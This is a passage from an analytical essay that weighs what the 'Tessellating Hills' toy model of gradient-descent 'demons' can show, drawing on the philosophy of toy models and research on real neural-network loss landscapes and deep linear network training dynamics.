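Pope discussed the model in a long critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. Yudkowsky had compared alignment with cryptography, where people prove their expertise by breaking other people's systems. Pope replied that a break in computer security is usually easy to recognise, whereas in alignment people disagree about what a result means. He gave Tessellating Hills as one of two examples of such disagreement.

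Pope considers the scenario extremely unnatural and nothing like normal deep learning practice, so nobody knew whether it was a proof of concept for real systems. Mini's version was a bit more like real training, though still vastly smaller, and people also disagreed about how to interpret it. Neither version clearly demonstrated that gradient descent produces demons under realistic conditions, much less that they would be bad for alignment.

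Most of this is hard to dispute. DaemonicSigil had already called the model contrived, and the reruns don't change that. But Pope puts too much weight on the number of dimensions. Mini's version resembles a real network only in having more parameters, and 1,000 is still tiny. It still has no network, no data and no lowest point, and its hills still grow without limit by design.

Pope also argued that if deep learning produces demons, the brain probably does too, and that they might be part of how human values form. In that case, preventing them could be disastrous. This argument depends on a long series of assumptions, and it is about whether demons would be harmful, not whether training produces them.

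The commenter in *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* went further than Pope and took the rerun as a sign that such worries may shrink as AI becomes more capable. That doesn't follow, since adding coordinates to a sum of waves doesn't make anything more capable. The commenter's better point was that the original post almost certainly had far more readers than the rerun, so people who heard of the trap may never have heard that anyone questioned it. The person arguing the other side disputed what "security mindset" means but didn't address the rerun.

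The dispute has lasted partly because few people have run the code and reported what happened. The published run, the one-dimensional version and Mini's version are each a single run, apart from the few extra seeds that DaemonicSigil tried. A few hundred runs with wavevectors of constant length, with and without momentum, would show how robust the trap is across landscapes of this kind, but not whether a network's loss has hills that grow in the direction they push.

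## What can a deliberately simple model establish?

How much Tessellating Hills can tell anyone about real networks depends on the kind of claim they want to draw from it.

A possibility claim is that something can happen, a mechanism claim is about how it happens, a prevalence claim is about how often, and a magnitude claim is about how large the effect is. The worry that demons could spoil the training of a large network involves all four, since a demon that forms once in a billion runs, or raises the loss by only 0.1%, would not be worth much attention.

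### What one example can settle

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Tessellating Hills gives a loss function on which gradient descent starts on a smooth path that runs downhill forever, but leaves the path and gets stuck. This refutes the claim that no loss function can cause this failure. Someone can accept the example and still believe that the failure never happens when the loss comes from a network and data.

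We can't estimate from this example how often traps occur in real training runs, because DaemonicSigil designed the function to produce a demon. Someone who is looking for a trap and can choose any function will probably find one, whether traps occur in half of real runs or one in a billion, so finding one doesn't help us decide between those rates.

Randomly sampling real training runs, by contrast, would give evidence about how common demons are. If one run picked at random contained a demon, a rate below 5 per cent would be hard to believe, since at such a rate a random pick would find one less than one time in twenty. Three hundred random runs without a demon would suggest a rate below about 1 per cent.

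A constructed example can still give weak evidence about how often a trap occurs, because a trap that needs only a few common ingredients is more likely to arise without being designed. The short formula for Tessellating Hills is a poor guide to how common its ingredients are. For example, the factor xⱼ is a single symbol, but nobody knows what properties a network and its data would need to produce it.

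Magnitudes are worse still, because the builder sets them. In t steps, noise moves a side coordinate by about s√t, where s is the noise per step. By the rough calculation used earlier, the runaway from there takes about 1/(g·s√t) more steps, with the steering strength g also measured per step. The two times are equal when

t = (g·s)^(−2/3).

Since g is proportional to ε², making ε ten times smaller delays the runaway about twentyfold, from roughly 2,500 steps to more than 50,000. The size of the shortfall caused by the trap is just as arbitrary, because the main slope has no bottom and the ball's shortfall keeps growing with the number of steps counted. The usual losses for networks, by contrast, can't fall below zero.

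Simple models are most useful for claims about mechanisms, because one can change a single ingredient and leave everything else alone. George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, which the economist Robert Sugden examines in detail in *Credible Worlds* (2000), is an example. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so both could gain from a sale. But only the owner knows how good the car is, and buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Quality is spread evenly from zero upwards. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average car on sale is worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer. Buyers therefore won't pay p, whatever the price, and no cars are sold. In a second version, the owners know no more than the buyers, and trade goes ahead normally. The two versions differ only in what the owners know, so the owners'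 extra knowledge must be what stops trade in the model.

Tessellating Hills lacks a second version of this kind, although the run suggested earlier, with hills that grow equally fast everywhere, would supply one.

Even then, the result would hold only with the model's other settings fixed. Sugden points out that Akerlof's proof has the same limit. It establishes how one variable affects another while the rest keep the values the model gives them, but Akerlof wants readers to believe something about markets in general. No deduction inside the model can justify that broader claim, and philosophers of science disagree about what can.

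### Possible and actual explanations

What a simple model can establish may depend on whether it belongs to a tested theory. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) calls a toy model embedded if it does and autonomous if it doesn't. Its example of an embedded model uses Newton's laws to describe the Sun and a single planet. Physicists can use the same laws to add the other planets and calculate a more accurate orbit. The simple model can therefore give a how-actually explanation, one that is at least approximately true of the real causes.

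Reutlinger and colleagues' main example of an autonomous toy model is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of agents live on a grid, and an agent moves if fewer than about 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. The grid soon separates into sharply divided areas, although the rule does not require any agent to live in one. Reutlinger and colleagues regard this as a how-possibly explanation. Mild preferences could produce segregation, but the model gives no evidence that they did so in Chicago, and there is no tested theory of how to add income or education to it.

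Tessellating Hills belongs partly to each type. The rule for gradient descent is known exactly, so anyone adding momentum or changing the step length knows which equations to use. But the landscape is autonomous, because no theory specifies which terms to add to a sum of growing waves to get the loss of a language model. The model therefore gives at most a how-possibly explanation of why a training run might stall.

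Reutlinger and colleagues don't consider this a failure. How-possibly explanations can correct mistaken beliefs about what is possible, help students, and lead to better models. In one economic model, randomly chosen pairs of agents pool all their money and split it at random, which gives roughly the right shape for the distribution of incomes. When later researchers let the agents hold back some savings, the model fit the data better. But adding detail also makes a model harder to understand. A model of unemployment in Stockholm had 87,924 agents with realistic histories, and Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone could grasp how it works. This problem is extreme in deep learning, because a fully realistic model of a training run would have to be the run itself.

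Sugden thinks Schelling gives people some reason to believe that mild preferences do cause segregation, not just that they could. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia expects it in Cleveland, and Sugden sees the step from an imaginary city to a real one as the same kind of inference. He asks whether Cleveland's geography is any more like Baltimore's than like Schelling's checkerboard.

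The inference is stronger when the imaginary world is more credible. Sugden compares a credible world to a realistic novel, whose events never happened but could have. The model's assumptions have to be consistent with each other and with what people know about real causes. Schelling's are, because there is independent evidence that many people dislike being heavily outnumbered.

The assumptions of Tessellating Hills fit together well enough, but they have no such outside support. Sugden describes three ways to reason from a model in which some factor causes some result:

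- **Explanation:** the factor and the result both occur in the real world, so the factor probably causes the result there too.
- **Prediction:** the factor occurs in the real world, so one should expect the result.
- **Abduction:** the result occurs in the real world, so one should suspect the factor.

Here the factor is hills that grow in the direction they push, and the result is a stalled run. Explanation and prediction both require evidence that networks have such hills, which the post doesn't offer. Abduction requires only stalled runs, which are common, so it is the easiest of the three inferences to make. It is also the least reliable, because runs stall for many ordinary reasons.

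### Do the missing details matter?

A model can leave out nearly everything and still explain something if the missing details make no difference. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defend a strong version of this idea. As Mark Povich summarises it in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018), a minimal model explains because there is a "story about why large classes of features are irrelevant", not because it represents the relevant features accurately. Physicists can sometimes supply part of that story with the renormalisation group, a technique that averages over fine details in stages to find which ones affect large-scale behaviour.

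Povich argues that this technique can't provide a full explanation by itself. Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that Batterman and Rice's account may reduce to the more familiar view that a model explains by sharing relevant features with its target. *Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2022) defends Batterman and Rice, replying that Lange misunderstands the purpose of such explanations.

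Judging Tessellating Hills doesn't require settling this dispute, because the model falls short of what both views require. Some of the details it omits hardly matter, such as the exact shape of the ridges. Any repeating ridge can be broken into parallel sine waves, and by the earlier drift formula, low waves of this kind all push the ball in the same direction. But this argument doesn't cover everything the model omits. Momentum probably matters, and the growth of the hills certainly does. Whether a network has anything similar to that growth depends on its architecture and data, so those details can't be irrelevant.

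A more practical approach is to change a model's details and see whether the result changes. Richard Levins's *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they agree, the result probably doesn't come from any one simplification. Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) developed this into a general account. The aim is to find a conditional statement that systems with a certain core structure will tend to behave in a certain way if nothing interferes.

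The Volterra principle in ecology is a good example. It implies that a pesticide that kills both a pest and its predators can leave more of the pest. In the simplest equations, V is the number of prey and P the number of predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

The populations balance at V = m/(ab) and P = r/a. The poison lowers the prey's growth rate r and raises the predators' death rate m, so the balance moves towards more prey and fewer predators. In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman also examined the effect in models that follow individual animals.

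A model's result can have parameter, structural or representational robustness. The reruns of Tessellating Hills tested only parameter robustness, by changing ε, the random seed and the number of side coordinates. Adding momentum or a penalty on large parameters would test structural robustness. Testing representational robustness would require describing the system in a different way, perhaps by replacing the sum of waves with the loss of a small network.

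Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised robustness analysis as an attempt to confirm a theory without data, which they thought could work only in unusual circumstances. Weisberg replied that robustness can still give a result some confirmation. Orzack and Sober's argument is stronger for Tessellating Hills, because every version so far includes the factor xⱼ and so assumes that the hills grow.

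### The case from machine learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory of training, which it calls learning mechanics, is emerging. Part of its evidence is that researchers can solve some simplified settings exactly. Physicists use the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom for intuition about more complicated systems, and the paper argues that solvable networks are useful in the same way because they reveal mechanisms to look for in realistic networks.

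In the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, for example, how a network is scaled determines whether its weights barely move during training or it learns new internal features. The same contrast appears in finite networks. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the smaller one. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

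They also point out that the architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, and that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value. In their view, training is hard to understand because it is complex, not because anything about it is hidden. A how-possibly explanation is more valuable in deep learning than in sociology because researchers can repeat a training run with a suspected feedback loop removed, while nobody can rerun the history of Chicago with different preferences.

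Simon and colleagues want the theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. A predictive theory makes claims that can be checked with simple, repeatable measurements. A humble one is explicit about where it stops working, and they expect the theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. Tessellating Hills is both small and handcrafted, so a theory that describes real training well might fail on it, and that failure would not count much against the theory.

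Some of the solvable settings leave out a network's ability to learn features, and so tend to overestimate how much data it needs. Others keep more of the nonlinear behaviour, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each of these "captures a slice" and that no unified framework exists. Studying one slice may be enough to identify a mechanism, but is unlikely to show how often that mechanism matters, because this depends on everything else that happens during training.

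Their argument also gives only limited support to Tessellating Hills, because the solvable settings they discuss are simplified versions of a learning problem, usually with a network and a task. DaemonicSigil started from the behaviour and looked for a function that would produce it.

### Who chose the landscape?

The obvious objection to any handwritten loss is that its builder can make gradient descent do almost anything. Take

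L(x, y) = −x + c·(y − h(x))²,

where h is any gently curving function. This is a valley whose floor follows the curve y = h(x) and slopes down towards larger x. If c is 25 and the steps are small, a ball that starts on the floor stays within about 0.01 of the curve. Someone could draw the outline of a mountain range and the ball would trace it. The main restriction is that, without noise and with small enough steps, the loss has to keep falling, so the ball can never return to a place it has left. With so much freedom, it is no surprise that some loss function sends gradient descent off course.

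Tessellating Hills is better than this because nobody drew the ball's route, but its builder chose to make the hills grow. Sugden warns that when a model's assumptions don't form a natural whole, readers will suspect that the modeller has "cobbled together" the result. His warning doesn't quite fit here, but a similar suspicion is reasonable whenever the only basis for a model's most important assumption is that it produces the result.

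The best reply is to take the assumptions from an independent source. In layerwise linear models, for instance, researchers remove the nonlinear operations from a network but keep the multiplication of one layer by the next. The shape of the loss landscape then follows from the multiplication, the data and the loss function, so researchers don't choose it directly. They still make some choices, because exact solutions usually require simplified data and carefully chosen starting weights. Even so, it is much harder to build in a particular result, whether by accident or on purpose.

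Simplifying a real network can also remove the problem that researchers want to study. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear operations, in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. Every local minimum in these networks is as low as any other, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor one. But the networks can represent only linear functions, which excludes tasks such as parity, where the network must determine whether an odd number of the inputs in some unknown subset are switched on. Ordinary networks can represent parity, but gradient descent can't learn it efficiently in general.

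Furman and colleagues therefore want a simple model to include such hard tasks and be quick to evaluate, since slow learning would be unsurprising in a model that is slow to run. They studied tree tensor networks, which meet both conditions. For any task that such a network can represent, they proved that a local minimum whose parameters are as small as possible is also a global minimum. The difficulty can instead come from extremely flat saddles. For parity with n inputs, they found a saddle of order at least n/2 around a half-learned solution. With 20 inputs, moving a distance d away from it lowers the loss by an amount proportional to d¹⁰ at best, so a move of 0.1 lowers the loss by roughly a ten-billionth.

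The same concern applies to search pathologies. A deep linear network cannot have a bad local minimum, so the absence of one is no evidence that larger networks avoid them. Tessellating Hills has the opposite problem, since its hills are almost certain to overwhelm the main slope eventually. A model would be more informative if a demon might or might not form in it, depending on data and an architecture that nobody chose with that outcome in mind.

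## How do real loss landscapes differ from invented ones?

Tessellating Hills differs from a real network's loss landscape in several ways. The function of a real network's extra parameters matters more than their number, although critics have mostly pointed to how few parameters Tessellating Hills has.

| Feature | Tessellating Hills | A typical network's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A handwritten formula with random waves | Architecture, data and scoring formula |
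| Lowest value | None | Zero or higher |
| Parameters | 17 | Thousands to many billions |
| Symmetry | Repeats along x₀, lower each time | Many settings give exactly the same loss |
| Good solutions | None, since the loss can always fall further | Low-loss regions, often connected |

The most obvious difference is that the invented landscape has no lowest point, but this had no effect on the published run. A lowest point can prevent a trap only if the search gets near it before the trap forms. In 5,000 steps of 0.2, the ball could not get much more than 1,000 units from its starting point. If the main slope and the growth of the hills both levelled off beyond 1,100 units, the loss would have a lowest value, as a network's does, and the run would be exactly the same.

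Real and invented landscapes differ more in their symmetries. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, doesn't change its predictions. *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, 2026) notes in its review of loss landscape research that these swaps guarantee many local minima with exactly equal loss. A layer of 50 units has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orderings, and it makes no difference which one a training run ends up in.

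The hills in Tessellating Hills keep the same height along x₀, so the landscape repeats exactly, except that each repeat is 2π lower than the last. Every local minimum therefore has an endless series of ever deeper copies, and an optimizer that stops in one always misses a better one. The number of local minima alone is a poor measure of how much harm they do.

### Does high dimension remove traps?

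A stationary point, where the slope is zero in every direction, is a local minimum if the loss curves upwards in all of them. If the loss curves downwards in some directions, the point is a saddle, and gradient descent can leave it.

A popular argument assumes that each direction is equally likely to curve upwards or downwards, independently of the others. With n parameters, the chance that all n directions curve upwards is then 2⁻ⁿ. This is 1 in 4 for two parameters, about 1 in 131,000 for the 17 parameters of Tessellating Hills, and less than 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred. By this argument, a network with billions of parameters would have practically no local minima.

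Yet the ball in Tessellating Hills did reach a valley. One problem with the coin-flip argument is that it counts stationary points, when what matters is where gradient descent goes. For the loss cos x₁ + cos x₂ + … + cos xₙ, exactly one in 2ⁿ stationary points is a minimum, as in the coin-flip argument, but gradient descent still reaches a minimum from almost every starting point.

The other problem is that the coin flips for different directions aren't independent. On a single wave, the curvature along the wave's own direction is −|K|² times the height, so the ground curves upwards wherever it is low. For a sum of waves with the same |K|, the curvature averaged over all directions is proportional to the depth below the mean. So where a ball has descended a long way, upward curvature is much more likely than a coin flip suggests.

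Dependence can also make minima rarer. With two parameters, the loss can curve upwards along both axes but downwards along a diagonal. In a standard random model with no preferred direction, a hand calculation gives a 15 per cent chance of a minimum, compared with 25 per cent if the signs of the two curvatures were independent.

A more careful version of the argument accounts for the height of the loss. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff et al., 2014) summarises earlier theory on random functions of many variables. According to that theory, stationary points far above the global minimum are almost always saddles, and local minima can be plentiful but nearly all have a loss close to the lowest possible.

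The effect of adding dimensions depends on the function. Suppose each of 100 parameters has its own loss with a deep dip and a shallow one, and gradient descent finds the deep dip 90 per cent of the time. The chance of finding all 100 deep dips is about 1 in 38,000, but nearly every run misses about ten, so the runs end with similar losses. In this example, adding dimensions makes the results more uniform and the global minimum harder to reach.

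### The spin-glass episode

Choromanska and colleagues wanted to explain why large networks trained from different random starts perform about equally well. They used spin glasses, which are models of magnets whose atoms point in irregular directions. Physicists had already worked out where the stationary points of these models lie.

Choromanska and colleagues linked a network's loss to spin glasses by writing the network's output as a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. If every unit on a path is switched on, the path contributes its input multiplied by all the weights along it. To make the sum tractable, they gave every path its own independent random input, although one input feeds many paths in a real network. They also assumed that each path is switched on with the same probability, independently of the inputs, and that weights repeat evenly across the network and lie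 on a sphere. Under these assumptions, the loss has the same form as the energy of a known spin glass.

In a very large spin glass, almost all the local minima lie in a narrow band just above the lowest possible energy. The stationary points above this band are saddles with many downhill directions. Gradient descent should therefore reach the top of the band easily and then stop, because reaching the global minimum would take exponentially long. Choromanska and colleagues argued that this isn't a problem for neural networks, because the global minimum often fits the training data too closely to be useful.

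"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" compared simulated spin glasses with 1,000 networks trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits. The networks had one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units. In both systems, final losses varied less from run to run as size increased, and smaller systems ended in poor minima more often. In the networks, the correlation between training loss and loss on new images fell from 0.76 with 25 units to 0.41 with 500.

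This is weak evidence that a network's landscape resembles a spin glass, because many systems become more uniform as they grow. The example with 100 separate dips does too, and it is neither a network nor a spin glass. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) extended the calculation to other types of unit, but called the assumptions behind the original link "very strong".

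*Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues, 2018) more directly compares how neural networks and a spin glass change over time. The researchers trained four networks, ranging from small ones to an 18-layer image classifier with about 20 million weights, and compared them with a standard spin glass after sudden cooling. They recorded the loss over time and how far the weights moved between pairs of moments.

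The networks and the glass both slowed down with age, so the longer a network had trained, the longer its weights took to move a given distance. But the networks went on to reach practically zero loss, the lowest value possible, whereas the glass stayed in wide minima well above its lowest energy. A glass with as many variables as these networks have weights would need an exponentially long time to get lower. Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that the networks slowed down because more and more directions became flat, not because they had to cross barriers. Networks with too few parameters for their task did behave like typical glasses.

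*Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (Kerr Winter and Janssen, 2024) tested the comparison again, with about 10,000 small networks and ordinary glasses. Particles in an ordinary glass are stuck in a disordered arrangement and rattle in cages formed by their neighbours before they escape. The networks' weights showed no such cages, and the time they took to move away from their old values didn't grow without limit as the noise fell. The weights did age when the noise was low, and they lost their resemblance to earlier values at a rate that glass theory predicts.

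Size also mattered here. The final loss dropped from about 10⁻² to about 10⁻¹⁰ once a network had more than about 0.18 weights per training example. Even above that ratio, training from some starting points never brought the loss close to zero.

The spin-glass model was therefore wrong about where large networks stop, even though it was derived from a network, and Tessellating Hills has no such link. The later results are also evidence against serious traps in the runs they cover, because a trapped run could not have reached zero loss. The same check doesn't work for language models. Text is partly unpredictable, so their loss stays well above zero even when training goes well, and nobody knows the lowest loss a given model could reach.

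### Paths between solutions

Two training runs from different random starts usually end at very different parameter settings. A straight line between them often crosses a region of high loss, but there is frequently a curved path along which the loss hardly rises. Researchers call this mode connectivity, where "mode" means a trained solution.

A tiny network shows why such paths exist. Suppose its output is a·b, its target is 1, and its loss is (ab − 1)². The settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss. Their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of about 0.32, but the curve b = 1/a connects the two settings, and the loss is zero everywhere along it.

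The setting (−1, −1) also has zero loss, but it is cut off from these two because any path to it passes through a = 0 or b = 0, where the loss is 1. Adding a second unit, so that the output is ab + cd, connects them without raising the loss. As a and b shrink to zero, cd can rise to 1 to keep the output unchanged, then fall back to 0 as a and b move to −1.

The recent evidence comes mostly from small networks. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, trained five networks to recognise handwritten digits. They then pulled four of them towards the fifth by penalising their distance from it, and retrained after each increase in the penalty. The error stayed almost constant along the way.

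The same landscape also has abrupt features. When Ersoy and colleagues pulled the networks towards zero instead, the error rose in five main jumps, and at each jump the network stopped recognising particular digits.

The optimiser affects how connected the solutions look. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) compared gradient descent on random batches with a method that also uses curvature. In three of four small networks, the barriers between solutions were lower for gradient descent. They trained 75 runs with each method but kept only the 48 with the lowest training loss, which probably excluded any badly stuck runs. This selection was reasonable for comparing good solutions, but it makes the result nearly useless for estimating how often runs get stuck.

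Straight paths are a stricter test of whether two solutions are connected. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, split training runs into branches that saw the data in different orders. The straight line between two branches' endpoints had low loss if they had shared enough of their early training, but not if they had shared none, even when everything else about the training was the same. Early training therefore has a lasting effect on where a network ends up. This isn't a search pathology, because the separate branches can be equally good.

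Yunis argues that mode connectivity separates neural networks from the simple models of the past. It does separate them from a landscape of isolated pits, but Tessellating Hills isn't quite such a landscape either. Fifty units from the smooth road, its hills are typically about 0.3 high. A path straight back to the road would probably climb no more than a unit or two, and from there the loss could fall forever. Gradient descent stays trapped because it follows the local slope, which doesn't lead to that path. Similarly, finding a low-loss path between two trained networks doesn't show that gradient descent could have found that path.

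### Traps that nobody designed

Some networks do have bad local minima. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) trained a "student" network to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. Each had one hidden layer, and the teacher's had 17 units. When the student also had 17 units, only 13 per cent of 10,000 random starts reached the global minimum. This rose to 59 per cent with one extra unit and 99.6 per cent with two. The last figure is less certain, because a separate comparison of training methods in the paper gives 77.5 per cent for plain gradient descent with two extra units.

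In these traps, some of the student's units point in the opposite direction to the teacher units they should match. The other units adjust to cancel the resulting error, so no slope remains to turn the misaligned units around. When Huang and colleagues required the units' weights to keep a fixed length and stay at right angles to each other, the other units could not adjust this way and the traps could not form, but training became too slow to finish.

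This result counts against the coin-flip argument, because the equations for these stationary points don't depend on the number of inputs. A student with 17 units and 10,000 inputs has 170,000 weights and still has the traps. Adding an eighteenth unit removes the traps with a single misaligned unit, but some with two or more remain. Extra parameters help only if they open a way out of a trap, and having many parameters doesn't guarantee that any of them will.

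These traps resemble Wentworth's demons more than an ordinary pit does, because the units hold each other in place. Huang and colleagues explain why the misaligned units can't turn back, but not whether the misalignment grew by reinforcing itself. The traps show that network losses can stop gradient descent without anyone designing them to, but they aren't yet an example of a search pathology.

Conversely, a landscape can have no bad valleys but still be hard to train on. Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, which are trees of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs together in weighted combinations and passes the result up the tree. A unit can act as a logic gate such as AND, so a tree can compute any logical formula that uses each input once.

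Furman and colleagues' proof that local minima are global covers only parameters that are as small as possible, but gradient descent that starts with such parameters keeps them that small in the limit of very small steps. For other parameters, they proved that a path leads from any imperfect setting to a lower loss without the loss ever increasing along the way. Loosening the proofs' assumptions arbitrarily can bring back bad local minima.

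Flat saddles can still make such a path impractically slow to follow. Suppose the loss near a saddle falls as −yᵖ, where y is the distance from it. Gradient descent then moves away at the rate

dy/dt = p·yᵖ⁻¹.

Getting from y = 0.1 to y = 1 takes about 1.2 units of time when p is 2, and more than a million when p is 10.

This escape also reinforces itself. When p is 3, the equation has the same form as the runaway in Tessellating Hills, where dx/dt = g·x². A long period of little movement followed by sudden movement could therefore mean that the search is escaping a saddle or heading into a trap. The loss helps to distinguish them, because it starts falling faster after a saddle.

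### The river valley

A simple landscape can also be based on an observation from real training. When a language model trains at a constant learning rate, its loss often stays fairly high, then drops sharply once the rate is cut near the end. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen et al., 2024) proposes that the loss landscape looks like a deep valley with a river at the bottom. In this picture, a high learning rate makes the parameters bounce between the valley walls while moving quickly downstream. Cutting the rate lets them settle near the river, and the loss drops to reflect the progress they had already made.

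A two-parameter version makes this concrete. Let the loss be

L(x, y) = −g·x + (h/2)·y²,

where x runs along the river and y across it. If the gradient in the y direction has random noise of size σ, a hand calculation puts the ball at an average height of about η·σ²/4 above the river for a small learning rate η. Its speed downstream is g·η per step. Cutting η tenfold therefore removes nine-tenths of the extra height, but also slows the ball tenfold.

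Wen and colleagues showed that a valley like this can arise when a model learns to predict each word from the one before it. They also used the valley picture to design a new schedule, which continues training from the model after the learning rate has been cut instead of going back to an earlier copy. For models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, this schedule was better than two existing ones at producing good models for several training budgets in a single run.

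The valley landscape is better supported by evidence than Tessellating Hills, although both are invented. Wen and colleagues began with a pattern in real training and used their landscape to design a schedule that improved training. The schedule's success doesn't prove that real loss landscapes have exactly this shape, since other landscapes might lead to the same schedule.

The river valley also offers an ordinary explanation for a loss that seems to have stalled, because the model may still be moving downstream. One could check by saving copies of the model at two points during the apparent stall and continuing to train each at a lower learning rate. The later copy should end with a lower loss if the model is moving downstream, and both should end at about the same loss if it is trapped.

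### Which differences matter for self-reinforcing traps?

Extra parameters can have opposite effects in the two kinds of landscape. Each new side coordinate in Tessellating Hills has its own splotch, so it adds hills as well as escape directions. This is another reason why Mini's rerun is weak evidence about large networks. An extra hidden unit in the student networks adds no such hills, and it opens a way out of some traps. This is a reason to expect fewer traps in large networks, but only in those with more capacity than their task needs.

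Tessellating Hills also lacks a sideways pull. The walls of a river valley would cancel small sideways pushes before they could add up, so a self-reinforcing pattern could build up only along the flatter directions. Networks have many of these directions; Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard report that most of the curvatures in trained networks are close to zero, with a few large positive ones. A penalty on large weights adds a weak pull towards zero in every direction, which should make a slow runaway harder to start.

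Most of this evidence concerns the shape of the landscape around trained networks. Low barriers between good solutions can exist with or without a self-reinforcing push. The best place to look for such a push is the sum over paths, where each path multiplies several weights together. Increasing one weight increases the effect of the others on the same path, much as the factor xⱼ makes the hills taller, but here the multiplication comes from the network itself.

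## What feedback arises from multiplying layers together?

The simplest network whose weights multiply each other has one input x, two weights a and b, and the output a·b·x. Its feedback can be solved exactly.

### Two weights and one target

Suppose the correct output is S·x, so that training has to bring the product ab to S. With squared error and inputs of unit variance, the loss is

L = ½(S − ab)².

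Gradient descent with very small steps then follows

da/dt = b(S − ab),

db/dt = a(S − ab).

The bracket is the remaining error. The growth rate of a is this error times b, and the growth rate of b is this error times a. Both weights therefore grow slowly while they are small, and as one grows, it speeds up the growth of the other.

It is easier to follow the product, u = ab. By the product rule,

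du/dt = (a² + b²)(S − u).

If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and both a² and b² are then the same as u. This gives

du/dt = 2u(S − u),

which is the logistic equation, also used for populations that grow towards a limit. At first u is tiny and grows exponentially at a rate of about 2S. Later the error runs out and growth stops. From a starting value u₀, the solution is

u(t) = S / (1 + (S/u₀ − 1)·e^(−2St)),

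and u reaches half its target at t = ln(S/u₀ − 1)/(2S).

A one-layer model with the output θ·x has no such feedback. Its weight follows dθ/dt = S − θ, so it moves fastest at the start and reaches half its target at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whatever the target is. The table compares the two models when they start from ab = 0.001 and θ = 0.

| Share of target reached | Two layers, S = 1 | Two layers, S = 0.5 | One layer, any S |
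|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.35 | 4.02 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 3.45 | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 4.55 | 8.41 | 2.30 |

When the product with the larger target is halfway to it, the other has reached only 6 per cent of its own target. A network that has to learn both therefore learns them roughly in stages, and a smaller starting value u₀ separates the stages further. Making u₀ ten times smaller delays the halfway point by 1.15 for S = 1 and by 2.30 for S = 0.5, but doesn't change how long each rise takes.

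On a loss curve, this can appear as a series of plateaus and drops. Each plateau occurs because weights are still too small to speed up each other's growth. The point a = b = 0 is a saddle, and training that starts near it takes time to move away from it.

### From two weights to a linear network

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) showed that a whole deep linear network can split into many copies of the two-weight problem. These networks have no nonlinear operations, but their training is still nonlinear because the weights multiply one another.

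They used a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to separate the correlations between the inputs and the correct outputs into independent patterns, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs with strength s. Each pattern is a mode, which here means an independent component of what the network has to learn, not a trained solution as in "mode connectivity". The network learns each mode along the logistic curve above, with s in place of S. A mode twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn.

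The exact solution assumes squared error and very small steps. It also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which researchers can arrange by preprocessing the data. Finally, the starting weights must line up with the modes, so that no mode affects another, and the layers must contribute equally to each mode, as when a = b. With small random starting weights, the layers contribute approximately equally, but the weights don't line up with the modes, so the modes compete for the same hidden units.

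Saxe and colleagues tested how much this matters with 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. In linear networks with small random starting weights, competition delayed learning somewhat, but the learning curves stayed reasonably close to the formula. The curves also stayed reasonably close for a network with a smooth nonlinear operation, tanh, in its hidden layer. They warned that this agreement was likely to depend on the problem, and did not expect their solutions to stay accurate once a network's nonlinear operations had their full effect.

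More layers strengthen the feedback. With D layers of equal weights, the product follows

du/dt = D·u^(2 − 2/D)·(s − u).

With two layers, the product again follows the logistic equation. As the number of layers D increases, early growth approaches the u² form of the runaway in Tessellating Hills. By a hand calculation, a three-layer product with a target of 1 takes about 9.1 units of time to grow from 0.001 to one half, compared with 3.45 for a two-layer product. Growing from 10 to 90 per cent of the target takes about 2 units in both cases, so the extra layer mostly lengthens the slow period before the rise.

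Researchers have since found the same order of learning in other simplified settings. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analysed a simplified model of next-word prediction and again found that the time to learn a component was inversely proportional to its strength. Most of the exact results assume noiseless training, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) mentions extensions to noisy training only for some special linear networks.

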